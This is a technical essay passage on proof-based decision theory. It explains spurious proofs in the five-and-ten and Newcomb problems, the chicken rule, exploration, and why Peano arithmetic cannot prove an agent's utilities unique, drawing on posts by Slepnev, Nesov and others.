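More reasoning would not help either. If the agent kept searching, it would find separate proofs that taking the 10-dollar bill yields 10, 0, and a billion. It could not learn from these proofs which utility to use. Together they imply A()≠10, which is true. Demski and Garrabrant call the error stable because the agent cannot get rid of it by learning more or thinking longer.

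People also hold odd beliefs about actions they know they will not take. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows she will take the 10 dollars and wonders what would have to be true for her to take the 5. Perhaps she would have to be blind. This strange prediction does no harm, because she still knows that taking 5 dollars is worse. The formal agent's strange prediction does harm because it is about the better option. Demski and Garrabrant find it hard to imagine a person in that position, and take this as a sign that human decision-making involves something nobody yet knows how to formalise.

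*On decision-prediction fixed points* has a closer human example. Someone who thinks she is incompetent may not believe she can improve, so she does not try, and she stays incompetent. Her low opinion of herself is accurate partly because she holds it.

### Would preferring the shortest proof help?

In the original problem, an agent that checks short proofs first and acts on the first comparison it finds will take 10 dollars. The proof of the real utilities takes only a few steps from the code of U(), while the proof of φ is longer because it has to use Löb's theorem. One possible rule, then, is to trust the consequence statement with the shortest proof.

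Demski and Garrabrant object that the real utilities have short proofs only because the world program is simple. They imagine replacing it with a program that provably behaves the same way but is harder to predict. The ordinary proof then gets longer, while a spurious proof can bypass the complications, as in Slepnev's example with the long computation. If the ordinary proof grew to a million lines and the spurious one stayed at a thousand, an agent that prefers short proofs would take the 5 dollars, even though the choice it faces has not changed.

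Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured that a statement counts as a real consequence of a supposition if it has a short proof from that supposition and its negation has no comparably short one. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world that returns 5 for action 2. For action 1, it returns 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent searches for a proof, up to length n, that action 1 yields 10. It takes action 1 if it finds one and action 2 if it does not.

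Intuitively, action 1 would yield 10, since PA is consistent. But PA has a short proof that action 1 yields 0. The proof supposes that A()=1. Then the agent's search succeeded, so PA proves that action 1 yields 10. PA also proves A()=1 by retracing the agent's run, so it proves U()=10. But U()=10 requires PA to be consistent, so PA has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and the world program returns 0. The length of this proof grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n.

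The agent in fact takes action 2. PA can prove this by retracing the run, so it can also prove that action 1 yields 10, but only by a proof longer than n. If there were a shorter one, the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The shorter proof therefore gives the answer that seems wrong. According to the post, the fault lies in reasoning backwards from the action to the success of the search, although the search causes the action. This is logically valid, but people don't reason this way when they ask what an action would lead to. The Troll Bridge puzzle has the same structure.

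### Would a small chance of random action help?

Another idea is that the agent should never be certain of its own action. Certainty causes a similar difficulty for agents that use probabilities. Such an agent calculates the probability of an outcome given an action by dividing the probability of both together by the probability of the action. If it is sure that it will not take the 10 dollars, it has to divide zero by zero to find out what taking them would bring. A real machine can never be completely sure what it will do, because its hardware may fail.

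Demski and Garrabrant reply that uncertainty alone often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% certain it faces a five-and-ten problem can still make the spurious argument within that 95%. Even where uncertainty gives every action a well-defined expected utility, the value may be unreasonable. They describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The damage would also make it insane, with many other bad consequences, so it expects going right to turn out badly and goes left. This expectation is correct for damaged agents, but it isn't based on where the right-hand path leads.

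The agent does better if it takes each action now and then, a strategy called epsilon-exploration. If it faces the same two bills many times and picks one at random in a small share of the rounds, it will eventually take the 10-dollar bill and see that its estimate was too low, which it could not observe before. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about its normal choices. Exploration also has drawbacks, since some actions are irreversible and it departs from the original model, in which A() uses no randomness and runs only once.

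A further objection applies even if the agent can explore as often as it likes, because an action may have different results when others can predict it. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants to hire someone who would never steal. A single random theft may be profitable, because the interviewer could not foresee it or may not think one anomaly worth punishing. But an applicant who steals as a matter of course will not get the job. Exploration therefore gives the applicant a definite utility for stealing, based on real experience, but this utility is too high because it leaves out the effect of being predictably someone who steals.

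## How can an agent make sure that each action gets only one utility?

Random exploration gives every action some chance of happening, and the chicken rule has a similar effect without randomness. Under this rule, the agent takes any action that its theory S proves it will not take. If S is sound, it therefore cannot prove this about any action. S proves two different utilities for an action exactly when it proves that the agent will not take it, so a sound S proves at most one utility for each action.

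Nesov worked out the rule in April 2011 as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Later that year, Slepnev posed a thought experiment about agents with oracles, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gave a much cleaner result for it. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* presents that result.

### The agent with an oracle

The agent's program has three steps:

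```
def A():
    # Step 1: the chicken rule
    for each possible action a:
        if S proves "A()≠a":
            return a

    # Step 2: find the utilities
    for each possible action a:
        find a number u such that
            S proves "if A()=a then U()=u"
        if there is no such u:
            give up

    # Step 3: choose
    return the action with the highest u
```

The oracle answers every question about what S proves, so the program always finishes.

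In Newcomb's problem, S proves from the code of U() that action 1 yields 1,000,000 and action 2 yields 1,000. Slepnev's lemma says that if S is sound, it proves no other utility for either action. The proof is short:

1. Suppose S also proves "if A()=1 then U()=42".
2. S proves "if A()=1 then U()=1,000,000" as well. U() has only one value, so S proves A()≠1.
3. In step 1 of its program, the agent finds that S refutes action 1, and returns 1.
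4. So A()≠1 is false, and S has proved a falsehood. A sound theory cannot do that.

The same argument works for action 2. If S refuted both actions, the agent would return whichever it checked first, and S would still have proved a falsehood. So if S is sound, the agent always gets past step 1. It then finds utilities of 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, and takes action 1. The proof assumes that S is sound, which S cannot express about itself, and Slepnev agreed with a commenter that S cannot prove the lemma.

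If S is sound, step 1 of the program never returns anything. Removing it can still change what the agent does, because S proves things about the agent from its code. The agent in the five-and-ten problem would take 5 dollars if S proved A()≠10. An agent with the chicken rule would take the 10 dollars instead, which would make A()≠10 false. The derivation of □φ → φ then fails, so Löb's theorem can't be applied.

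The rule guarantees at most one utility per action, but S may be unable to prove any utility for some actions, for example when the outcome depends on another agent that also consults an oracle. Slepnev's agent then gives up. A commenter suggested assigning such actions a utility of 0. Slepnev replied that this would work as a program, but he was reluctant to call the result optimal in a world where some actions have no provable utility. He considered the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma easy for this kind of agent, and games with unequal payoffs very difficult.

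Nesov at first saw a wider use for the lemma. Because S refutes no action, adding the assumption A()=a to S gives a consistent theory for every a, and that theory could describe what would happen if the agent took a. He soon found this less interesting than he had hoped. Replacing the agent with an equivalent program that S cannot analyse would have the same effect, but it requires finding every place where the world depends on the agent, which was the original problem.

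### Why must the theory be sound?

Slepnev first wrote that a second utility for action 1 would make S inconsistent. A reader, Misha, corrected this, and the post now says "unsound". Another commenter explained that S is inconsistent only if it proves both A()≠1 and A()=1, and that the agent returning 1 does not mean S proves A()=1.

For an ordinary program it would mean that, because S can retrace a finished run. But this agent's run includes answers from the oracle. S can confirm a "yes" by checking the proof, but it has no general way to confirm a "no", because that would require showing that no proof of any length exists.

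The distinction can cost the agent money. Let S be PA plus the false axiom ¬Con(PA), the earlier example of a theory that is consistent but unsound, and let the agent check action 1 first. In Newcomb's problem, the following happens:

1. S proves that PA is inconsistent. S includes the axioms of PA, so it also proves its own inconsistency, □⊥.
2. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so S proves □(A()≠1).
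3. By the agent's code, if S proves A()≠1, the agent returns 1. S therefore proves A()=1, and hence A()≠2.
4. S is in fact consistent and proves A()=1, so it does not prove A()≠1. The oracle answers "no" for action 1.
5. The oracle answers "yes" for action 2, because S does prove A()≠2. The agent returns 2 and gets 1,000.

S is consistent here, but it proves the false statement A()=1, and it proves every utility for action 2. If the agent had checked action 2 first, the same reasoning would have led it to return 1 and collect 1,000,000, though only by luck.

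The lemma does not need S to be fully sound. With two actions, it is enough that S is consistent and does not prove its own inconsistency. Suppose S refuted the action that the agent checks first. S would also prove that this refutation exists, and therefore that the agent takes the action, so S would be inconsistent. Now suppose S refuted the other action. The agent's code makes it take that action unless S also refutes the first one, so S would prove that S refutes the first one. S can also prove that refuting the first action makes S inconsistent, so it would prove its own inconsistency, □⊥.

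### The agent as a formula

No one can build a provability oracle, but the definition of the agent does not need one. Arithmetic can express "S proves φ" as the sentence □φ, so a formula can describe what the program with the oracle would do. With PA as the theory and two possible actions, the description is:

- If □(A≠1), then A=1.
- Otherwise, if □(A≠2), then A=2.
- Otherwise, if there are numbers u and v, with u greater than v, such that PA proves "if A=1 then U=u, and if A=2 then U=v", then A=1.
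- Otherwise, A=2.

A's definition can mention A without being circular. Apart from the actions it assigns, the description mentions A only inside statements about what PA proves, where a formula's code number can stand for the formula itself. The diagonal lemma, which Gödel used to construct a sentence about its own provability, guarantees that a formula fitting the description exists. The lemma lets a formula refer to itself, much as quining lets a program refer to its own source code.

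Every fact about the agent is now a statement of arithmetic, and there is no oracle to describe separately. But in general, no program can compute which action the formula picks out.

This agent also always chooses an action, taking action 2 unless PA proves that action 1 is better. Unique utilities matter most when action 2 really is better, for example when action 1 has utility 5 and action 2 has utility 10. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take one of the actions, it could also prove that action 1 has the higher utility. The first two lines prevent this as long as PA is consistent and doesn't prove its own inconsistency, the same condition we found for the program with the oracle.

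In the slides *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev treats agents and worlds as sentences of PA in this way. He describes programs with provability oracles as equivalent to these sentences, and programs that search up to a fixed proof length as "almost" equivalent. He also gives a version in provability logic, a formal logic that treats □ as a basic symbol and leaves out numbers. An ordinary program can work out what such an agent does, because a known procedure decides every question in this logic.

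### The rule without an oracle

An ordinary agent cannot check proofs of every length to see whether S refutes an action, but it can check all proofs up to a length limit. Nesov described this version in 2012 and called it the finite diagonal step. He compared it to the standard proof that no program can predict, for every program, whether it will halt. If such a predictor existed, one could write a program that looks up the prediction about itself and does the opposite. The chicken rule treats S as the predictor. This does not rule out the existence of S, but it prevents S from predicting what the agent does.

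The limit depends on L, the length of the longer of the two intended proofs, which derive the utilities 1,000,000 and 1,000 from the code of U(). If L is 2,000 symbols and the agent searches through proofs in order of length, it will have found both utilities once it has checked all proofs of up to 2,000 symbols. It only has to avoid refuting its own actions until then.

A limit of L on the diagonal step would achieve that, but it would not rule out rival utilities. The agent could still find a 1,900-symbol proof that action 1 yields 0, and act on it. Nesov therefore sets the limit a little above 2L. The rival proof and the intended proof together refute action 1. If joining them takes another 100 symbols, the refutation has at most 4,000 symbols. An agent that first checks every proof of up to 4,100 symbols would have found it and taken action 1.

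Nesov concludes that this cannot happen if S is sound. If the agent is an ordinary program, S only needs to be consistent. If the agent found a refutation of action 1 and returned 1, S could prove A()=1 from the steps of the run, which would contradict the refutation. So if S is consistent, there is no rival proof within the first 2,000 symbols, and the agent one-boxes.

The two versions of the rule guarantee different kinds of uniqueness. If the agent has an oracle and S is sound, S proves only one utility for each action, no matter how long the proofs are. The bounded rule, which needs no oracle, only ensures that the agent finds no more than one utility for each action before it acts. Once the agent has returned 1, S proves every utility for action 2, as it does for any ordinary program that has finished.

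The programmer also has to know L in advance. A commenter called endoself objected that the limit is part of the agent's code, so raising it might lengthen the proofs about the agent, including the intended ones. The programmer would then have to raise the limit again. Nesov agreed that this is possible and replied that the method needs an upper bound on L that still holds after the limit is raised.

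In Newcomb's problem this is easy, because the intended proofs use the code of U() but not the code of A(). Even proofs that have to quote the agent's code need not grow much as the limit rises, since a limit ten times as high takes only one more digit to write. The objection is serious for worlds where the intended proof has to follow the agent's search step by step. Such a proof is longer than the search, whatever the limit, so no limit can reach 2L.

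An agent can also ensure this without knowing L. It goes through all proofs in order of length, records the first utility it finds for each action, and immediately takes any action it finds refuted. It stops once it has a utility for every action. If the last utility comes from a proof of length n, no refutation shorter than n exists. If one did, the agent would have taken the refuted action and S would be inconsistent. J. Barkley Rosser compared proofs in a similar way in 1936 to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

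This agent gives up part of Nesov's guarantee. It cannot get a spurious utility by first refuting the action, because its search would find the refutation earlier and trigger the rule. But it might find a spurious proof that doesn't first refute the action before it finds the intended proof. The two proofs together would refute the action, but that refutation might take more than n symbols, and the agent would have stopped by then.

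### What happens if the agent leaves the rule out?

Benson-Tilsen argued that agents of this kind can be sure of the best result only by threatening actions they will never have to carry out, even though such threats seem wasteful. If an agent lacks the rule for some action, S has a way to refute that action.

Suppose an agent has two possible actions and chooses between them solely by which consequence statements the oracle reports as provable in S. Suppose also that S can prove the real utility of each action from the code of the world. If S proves that the agent won't take an action, the oracle reports that every utility is provable for that action, so the agent cannot tell what it would really yield.

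If S refuted both actions, the agent would still have to do something. Call the action it would take in that case b, and the other action c. Now suppose that the agent does not apply the rule to c, so that if S refuted only c, the agent would take b. Then:

1. If S proves A()≠c, either S refutes both actions or it refutes only c. The agent takes b in both cases.
2. So if S proves A()≠c, then A()≠c is true. S can derive this from the agent's code.
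3. By Löb's theorem, S proves A()≠c.
4. The agent takes b.

None of these steps depends on what c would yield. The agent would take b even if the world program returned 5 for b and a billion for c. To be sure of getting the better result in every such world, the agent has to take c when S refutes only c, as the chicken rule requires.

Benson-Tilsen's own theorem concerns the agent from the previous section, which stores the first provable utility on its list for each action. He proves that someone who knows only the possible actions and utilities can guarantee the best result with just one policy. That policy is to start every list with a value at least as high as every possible utility, or with a symbol for infinity if there is no highest utility.

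Starting with infinity is another form of the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, it would also prove every utility for that action, so the agent would store infinity for it. The agent would then take an action with infinity stored. Infinity is stored only for actions that PA proved the agent doesn't take, so PA would have proved a falsehood.

Benson-Tilsen describes the rule as a way for the agent to sabotage its self-knowledge. He calls this strategy unappealing, though it may be unavoidable for agents that can see every logical consequence of their beliefs. He is also unsure whether an agent that can edit its own code would keep the rule.

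### Searching from the best outcome down

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) again discusses the agent that searches the outcomes from best to worst and has no explicit chicken rule. The paper explains why this search works when the agent evaluates its own options, although it can fail when the agent evaluates another program.

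Suppose PA refuted some action a, meaning it proved that the agent does not take a. PA would then also prove that a leads to the best outcome on the list, so the agent would stop in the first round of its search and return an action that provably leads to that outcome. This action could not be a, because returning a would make PA's refutation false. So either the agent gets the best outcome, or PA refutes none of its actions.

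The agent therefore chooses well in both cases, but only the second guarantees that its utilities are unique. In a very small example from Slepnev's slides, someone offers the agent chocolate, and the agent says yes if PA proves that saying yes leads to chocolate, and no otherwise. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* describes this design as a sentence that is true if its truth provably implies the desired outcome.

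If saying yes gets the agent the chocolate, PA proves this from the terms of the offer. PA can also prove that this proof exists, so it proves that the agent says yes. PA therefore proves that the agent doesn't say no, and from this it proves both that saying no leads to chocolate and that saying no doesn't. The agent gets its chocolate, but the option it turned down has no unique utility.

If the offer is reversed so that saying no gets the chocolate, PA can prove that yes leads to chocolate only by proving that the agent doesn't say yes. The agent would respond to that proof by saying yes, so its only test now works as the chicken rule for yes. Since PA is sound, it does not prove that the agent doesn't say yes, and the agent says no and gets the chocolate. PA also does not prove that the agent doesn't say no, since that would mean proving the false statement that it says yes. Each answer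 now has only one provable outcome, although the agent's program has not changed.

An agent can apply the rule through its list of outcomes, as Slepnev's Newcomb agent does. That agent first checks whether taking one box provably gets it the contents of two full boxes, and then whether taking two boxes does. Neither is possible with a perfect predictor, so a proof of either statement would imply that the agent doesn't take the action it mentions. The agent would respond by taking that action. The first two checks therefore apply the chicken rule to both actions.

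In Soares and Fallenstein's Prisoner's Dilemma, the list starts with a payoff of 3, which neither player can get when playing against a copy. A top outcome that no action can reach serves the same purpose as the infinity in Benson-Tilsen's lists. When an action can reach the top outcome, as in the first chocolate offer, the agent may find that outcome before it has checked every action in this way.

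The agent in *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* looks for lower bounds instead of exact utilities, such as "if A()=1 then U() is at least 1,000,000", and takes the action with the highest bound it finds within a time limit. Many bounds are provable for each action, and they do not conflict, because a utility of at least 1,000 is also at least 999. If S is sound, the bound for the action the agent takes is true. So once the search is long enough to find the bound of 1,000,000, the agent must receive at least that much, which in Newcomb's problem it can do only by taking one box. But the programmer again has to choose a time limit, and the agent no longer has a table with one utility for each action.

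### Moving the decision into the theory

In 2012 Nesov also tried a more radical change. In *Consequentialist formal systems*, the theory does the deciding, and the agent only carries out what it proves. The theory gets an extra axiom for each statement T and each possible utility u:

*If (□T → U()=u) and U()≤u, then T.*

If proving T would bring about the highest possible utility, then T holds. The agent links its action to a new symbol B that has no other meaning. It returns 1 if it finds a proof of B, and 2 if it finds a proof of ¬B.

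Suppose action 1 yields 10, action 2 yields 5, and the theory proves that the utility is never above 10. If the theory proved B, the agent would take action 1 and the utility would be 10. This meets the axiom's condition, so the theory proves B, and the agent finds the proof and takes action 1.

The statements that guide this agent begin with "if the theory proves that the agent takes action 2" instead of "if the agent takes action 2". Nesov considered this the main technical difference. A theory that proves A()=1 also refutes A()=2, but if it is consistent, it cannot refute □(A()=2), because it would have to prove that it does not prove everything, which amounts to proving its own consistency. The agent therefore cannot derive spurious utilities in the usual way, and it needs no chicken rule.

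Nesov listed serious limits of the proposal. It works only when the theory can prove what the highest utility is and that the agent can reach it, so it doesn't help an agent that must settle for a good result. It also creates a new kind of spurious proof. Once the theory proves that the utility is at its maximum, the axiom's condition also holds for other statements, and the theory proves them all.

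A commenter called Stuart then found that the axioms fail even before any decision. Let T be the absurdity ⊥, and let v be the known maximum. The axiom then becomes (□⊥ → U()=v) → ⊥. The theory therefore refutes □⊥ → U()=v, which is false only if □⊥ is true and U() differs from v. So the theory proves □⊥, its own inconsistency. Hence it proves □T for every T, which reduces the axiom to "if U()=u then T". If the theory can also prove that U() has one of finitely many values, it proves every statement T and so is actually inconsistent.

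Nesov accepted the objection and added it to the post. A commenter suggested replacing the axiom with a rule of inference, which would let the theory derive T once it had proved the condition, but not reason backwards from the falsity of T. The commenter was not confident that this would work, and Nesov preferred to keep the standard rules of inference if he could.

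## Can the agent's own theory prove that its utilities are unique?

The uniqueness lemma mostly claims that certain proofs do not exist. In Newcomb's problem, S proves that taking box 2 alone yields 1,000,000, and if S is sound, it does not prove that this yields 42 or any other number. S can prove that the first proof exists, but it cannot prove that the others don't. In a reply under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev agreed that S cannot prove the lemma, but did not explain why.

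### Why one missing proof is too much to prove

S is consistent if there is at least one sentence it does not prove. S can prove this implication about itself, which is the obstacle to proving that its utilities are unique. Let φ be the sentence "if A()=1 then U()=42".

1. If S proves the absurdity ⊥, it proves everything, including φ. S can prove this implication: □⊥ → □φ.
2. Turned around, the implication is ¬□φ → ¬□⊥. The right-hand side is Con(S).
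3. Suppose S proved ¬□φ, the sentence stating that S does not prove a utility of 42 for action 1. S would then prove Con(S).
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S would be inconsistent.

A consistent S therefore cannot prove that it doesn't prove φ. The argument doesn't depend on the content of φ, so it applies to every sentence. The lemma includes infinitely many claims of this kind, one for each wrong utility of each action, and S cannot prove any of them.

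The claim that no action has two provable utilities is no easier to prove. It doesn't specify 42 or any other value as the provable utility, but it would be false if S were inconsistent, so it also implies Con(S).

This limit arises even without the chicken rule or an agent that reasons about itself. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that play the game after reading each other's source code. The simplest is DefectBot, whose entire program is to defect. PA proves that DefectBot defects against every opponent, but PA does not prove that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Ruling out such a proof also requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA with the extra axiom Con(PA) does.

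If S is sound, it can't prove that some action has two utilities either, because no action does. S therefore neither proves nor disproves that the utilities are unique.

But S does prove that each action has *at least* one provable utility, even though it can't prove that each has at most one. S proves "if A()=1 then U()=1,000,000", and because that proof can be checked in S, S also proves that the proof exists. The same holds for action 2 and its utility of 1,000.

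### A proof of uniqueness would undo itself

We can reach the same result without Gödel's theorem by following the agent's decision. Suppose S proved that each action in Newcomb's problem has only one provable utility.

1. S proves every utility for an action it refutes, and it can prove this about itself. So S would prove that it refutes neither action, which means that the chicken rule never returns anything.
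2. S also proves that it has proofs of 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2. Together with uniqueness, this would let S prove that the agent finds exactly these two numbers.
3. The agent returns the action with the higher number. S would therefore prove A()=1, and hence A()≠2.
4. S could check this proof, so it would prove that it refutes action 2. But in step 1 it proved that it refutes neither action. S would be inconsistent.

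If S could prove that the utilities are unique, it could predict the agent. The chicken rule prevents S from predicting the agent, so it also prevents S from proving that the rule works.

### What has to be assumed

Slepnev's lemma assumes that S is sound. Commenters on his post look for weaker assumptions that, unlike soundness, can be stated in S. The answer depends on an action's position in the list that the chicken rule goes through. In Newcomb's problem, an action has a second provable utility exactly when S proves that the agent doesn't take it, so it is enough to work out what would follow from such a proof.

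Let a and b denote the first two actions on the list. As the previous section showed, S refutes a only if S is inconsistent, and refutes b only if S proves its own inconsistency. The argument about a comes from a comment, which also states that S can formalise every step. S therefore proves "if S is consistent, S does not refute a", although it can't prove its own consistency.

The comment also claimed that the argument carries over to the second action on the list. Another commenter tried this for an agent with two actions and got a weaker result, which needs Con(S+Con(S)) instead of Con(S). Con(S+Con(S)) means that S remains consistent when Con(S) is added as an axiom. This is stronger than Con(S) because a consistent theory may wrongly prove its own inconsistency, and adding Con(S) to such a theory produces a contradiction. In symbols, Con(S+Con(S)) is ¬□□⊥, which means that S does not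 prove □⊥.

Con(S) alone is not enough for b, because the previous section's example, PA plus ¬Con(PA), is consistent but proves that the agent takes a, and so refutes b. The same commenter derived that the agent actually returns b if S is a theory of this kind, but assumed that S proves the agent will take one of only two actions, and did not know how to handle more than two. The assumption is unnecessary. The derivation used it to show that S does not refute a, which already follows because S is consistent and proves A()=a.

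The discussion stops at two actions, but the pattern continues. Let c be the third action on the list:

1. Suppose S proves A()≠c.
2. By the agent's code, if S refutes c but neither a nor b, the agent returns c.
3. S can formalise the arguments about a and b, so it proves that it refutes neither of them if S+Con(S) is consistent.
4. S can check the proof from step 1, so it proves Con(S+Con(S)) → A()=c.
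5. S also proves A()≠c, so it proves that S+Con(S) is inconsistent, which is □□⊥.

To rule this out, we have to assume that S does not prove □□⊥ (in symbols, ¬□□□⊥). The converse holds here too, because if S proves □□⊥, it proves that it refutes b, and so proves that the agent stops at a or b and never reaches c. Uniqueness is therefore equivalent to ¬□⊥ for the first action on the list, ¬□□⊥ for the second, and ¬□□□⊥ for the third, with one more □ for each further action. All of these are true if S is sound.

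These conditions concern only S, not the agent, the world program or the payoffs. So if two agents use the same theory, the chicken rule makes one take the first action on its list exactly when it makes the other do so, and S can prove this. This point appears in the comment with the argument about a, for a game between two agents.

Earlier in the same exchange, Slepnev had tried to show that an agent of his kind could not cooperate with an opponent that cooperates only if both provably make the same move. He reasoned that S cannot prove that the chicken rule never applies, and so cannot prove that the two agents act alike. The reply was that this reasoning would apply to any agent of this type, yet S certainly proves A()=A(). Slepnev accepted that his argument had a fatal mistake. S can prove that two programs return the same action even when it cannot prove which action that is.

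An action's place in the list affects how much we have to assume about arithmetic, but a small change to the rule removes this difference. Instead of considering the actions one by one, the agent could look for the shortest proof that refutes any action, and take that action. If several proofs are equally short, it uses the first in alphabetical order. If such a proof exists, S can verify that none of the finitely many earlier candidates refutes an action. S then proves that the agent takes the refuted action, so S is inconsistent. Con(S) is therefore enough for every action. No version of the rule could manage with less, because the uniqueness of even one action's utility implies Con(S).

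### A consistent theory that fails the agent

PA plus ¬Con(PA) falls exactly between the first two conditions, so the first action on the list has one provable utility and the second has all of them. In Newcomb's problem, the two possible orders compare as follows:

| | Action 1 checked first | Action 2 checked first |
|---|---|---|
| S refutes | action 2 | action 1 |
| S proves | A()=1 and U()=1,000,000 | A()=2 and U()=1,000 |
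| The agent returns | action 2 | action 1 |
| The agent receives | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

What S proves about the agent is false in both columns. The agent gets the good result in the second column because it takes whichever action is second on its list. It never compares utilities, so the million in the box doesn't affect its choice. Suppose we add a third action, taking neither box, with a utility of 0. If the programmer lists the actions as "one box, no box, both boxes", the agent takes neither box and gets nothing.

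Other faulty theories lead the agent to take other actions on the list. If S is inconsistent, the oracle answers "yes" to every question, and the agent takes the first action. If S is PA plus the false axiom that PA proves its own inconsistency, the agent takes the third.

Unlike PA, the theory with the axiom ¬Con(PA) settles whether its utilities are unique. It proves that it is inconsistent, so it proves that every number is a provable utility of every action. An agent that relied on this result would be right about the second action on the list and wrong about the first.

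Some proof-based agents still work when their theory is unsound. Barasz and colleagues describe FairBot, which cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. By Löb's theorem, two FairBots cooperate with each other. They still cooperate if one searches for proofs in PA plus ¬Con(PA) and the other in PA plus Con(PA), even though these theories contradict each other, because both include PA and the proofs they need are in PA. A false axiom can add proofs but not remove them, so it can't remove the proof that FairBot needs in order to cooperate, but it can add one that the chicken-rule agent needs not to exist.

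However, the unsound FairBot is not safe against an opponent that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent. The false axiom would let FairBot prove that this opponent cooperates, so FairBot would cooperate and the opponent would defect.

### Proving the lemma from outside

The lemma is a theorem of ordinary mathematics, even though S can't prove it. Suppose the agent uses PA. In ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the natural numbers form a set, and we can define truth for arithmetical sentences. ZFC then proves that PA's axioms are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth. So ZFC proves that PA is sound, and Slepnev's argument for the lemma works there. A comment under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes the argument as "probably valid in something like ZFC".

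For two actions, a much weaker theory is enough. PA with the single extra axiom Con(PA+Con(PA)) can formalize the arguments about both actions, so it proves that each action has only one utility provable in PA. PA plus Con(PA) proves this for the first action on the list but not for the second.

One reader thought that no sound theory could prove that the agent takes one box, written A()=1. It was clear to him that the agent does take one box and that S cannot prove it. He therefore asked which system, T, people were using when they concluded that A()=1, and why anyone should believe that T is sound. He argued that if T proves A()=1 and includes ordinary arithmetic, it also proves A()≠2. But the agent takes any action that its theory proves it does not take, so it would take action 2, and T would have proved something false.

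The mistake is in the phrase "its theory". As another commenter replied, the system in which we analyse the algorithm is not the one the algorithm uses. The chicken rule depends on what S proves, and S does not refute action 2. T does refute it, but the agent never consults T, so the rule is not triggered.

However, like the record of a finished run, T's proof of A()≠2 makes every utility for action 2 provable in T. T can still be sound, but a theory that proves the utilities unique in S and deduces the agent's choice from this does not have unique utilities itself. If the agent had compared the actions using T's theorems, it would have been exposed to all the spurious proofs that the chicken rule keeps out of S.

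The reader's argument does show that T could not have been the agent's own theory. If we replace S with T in the agent's code, we get a different program, whose chicken rule checks what T proves. T's theorem was about the old program. If T is sound, it cannot prove that the new program takes action 1.

According to one comment, the algorithm would work just as well if the agent used ZFC, but the proof of the lemma would then need the soundness of ZFC. By the argument at the start of this section, ZFC can't prove that this new agent's utilities are unique in ZFC, unless ZFC is inconsistent. A stronger theory might prove it, but that theory would be outside the agent.

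Mathematicians already accept that PA is sound when they use it for ordinary arithmetic, which is a good reason to accept the same assumption in the outside theory. It is a better reason than one reply gave, that assuming soundness does no further harm because an agent with a halting oracle is already impossible to build. The lemma requires PA to actually be sound, so the assumption can't be excused as an idealisation known to be false of real machines, as the oracle can.

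The reader then suggested that S could follow what he called common sense, in which "the agent won't take both boxes" does not imply that taking both boxes would yield a fortune. A refuted action would then not get every utility. The proof that S cannot establish uniqueness also depends on the principle that a contradiction implies everything, so it would not apply unchanged to a theory without that principle. But nobody in the discussion could give the rules of such a theory, and one participant replied that he did not know how to build one that could serve as S.

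### Does the agent need the proof?

The agent's program queries the oracle on whether S refutes either action, receives the answer "no" twice, finds one utility for each action and takes one box. It never checks whether those utilities are unique. This works only if S is sound enough, but the agent does not need a proof that it is. Benson-Tilsen likewise argues for the chicken rule from outside the agent's theory, by assuming that PA is sound.

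The oracle's answers during the program's run contain the information that S lacks. A single "no" means that S does not prove some sentence, so S is consistent. In Newcomb's problem, the second "no" implies Con(S+Con(S)). Anyone who trusts the oracle can infer from these two answers that both utilities are unique.

If the agent added the oracle's two answers to S as axioms before looking for utilities, it would search in a stronger theory than the one to which it had applied the chicken rule. The lemma covers only what S proves, and nothing would prevent the stronger theory from refuting an action. The agent could apply the rule again to the stronger theory, but it would then have new answers that this theory could not prove.

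Uniqueness matters more to someone evaluating the agent than to the agent itself. *Third-person counterfactuals* calls an agent and its universe "fully informative" if the theory proves exactly one outcome for each action. An evaluator can then say whether the agent chose the best action, though the post describes the resulting theorem on optimal choice as rather trivial. The evaluator has to know that the condition holds, while the agent only needs it to hold.

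The missing proof does make a difference if the agent can edit its own code. Benson-Tilsen was unsure whether such an agent would keep the chicken rule. If S is sound, the rule never returns an action, so it seems to do nothing. But S cannot prove that the rule never applies, so an agent that deleted only the lines it could prove to be idle would keep it. This is a poor reason for keeping the rule, because the agent would also have to keep an instruction such as "if S proves 0≠0, give all the money away", which it could not prove to be idle either.

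What an agent can prove also matters when agents reason about each other. FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could defect against such a program without losing anything. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot to cooperate only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot. The second condition excludes programs that cooperate with everyone.

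Suppose PrudentBot plays against a copy of itself and uses PA for both tests. The copy would defect against DefectBot, because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But PA can't prove that no such proof exists, so it can't prove that the copy would defect. Each program therefore fails the other's second test, and both defect. With the payoffs from the first section, each gets 1 instead of 2.

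Barasz and colleagues solve this by using PA plus Con(PA) for the second test only. PrudentBot can then prove what its copy would do against DefectBot, and the two cooperate. The first test has to stay in the weaker theory, PA, because PrudentBot would again fail to cooperate with itself if both tests used the same theory.

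## Is the one provable utility always the right one?

A PrudentBot that used PA for both of its tests would not cooperate with its copy, because PA cannot prove its own consistency. A world program can also make the payoff depend directly on whether PA is consistent. The agent may then find exactly one utility for each action, as the chicken rule guarantees, and still be wrong about what utility an action would produce.

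### Troll Bridge

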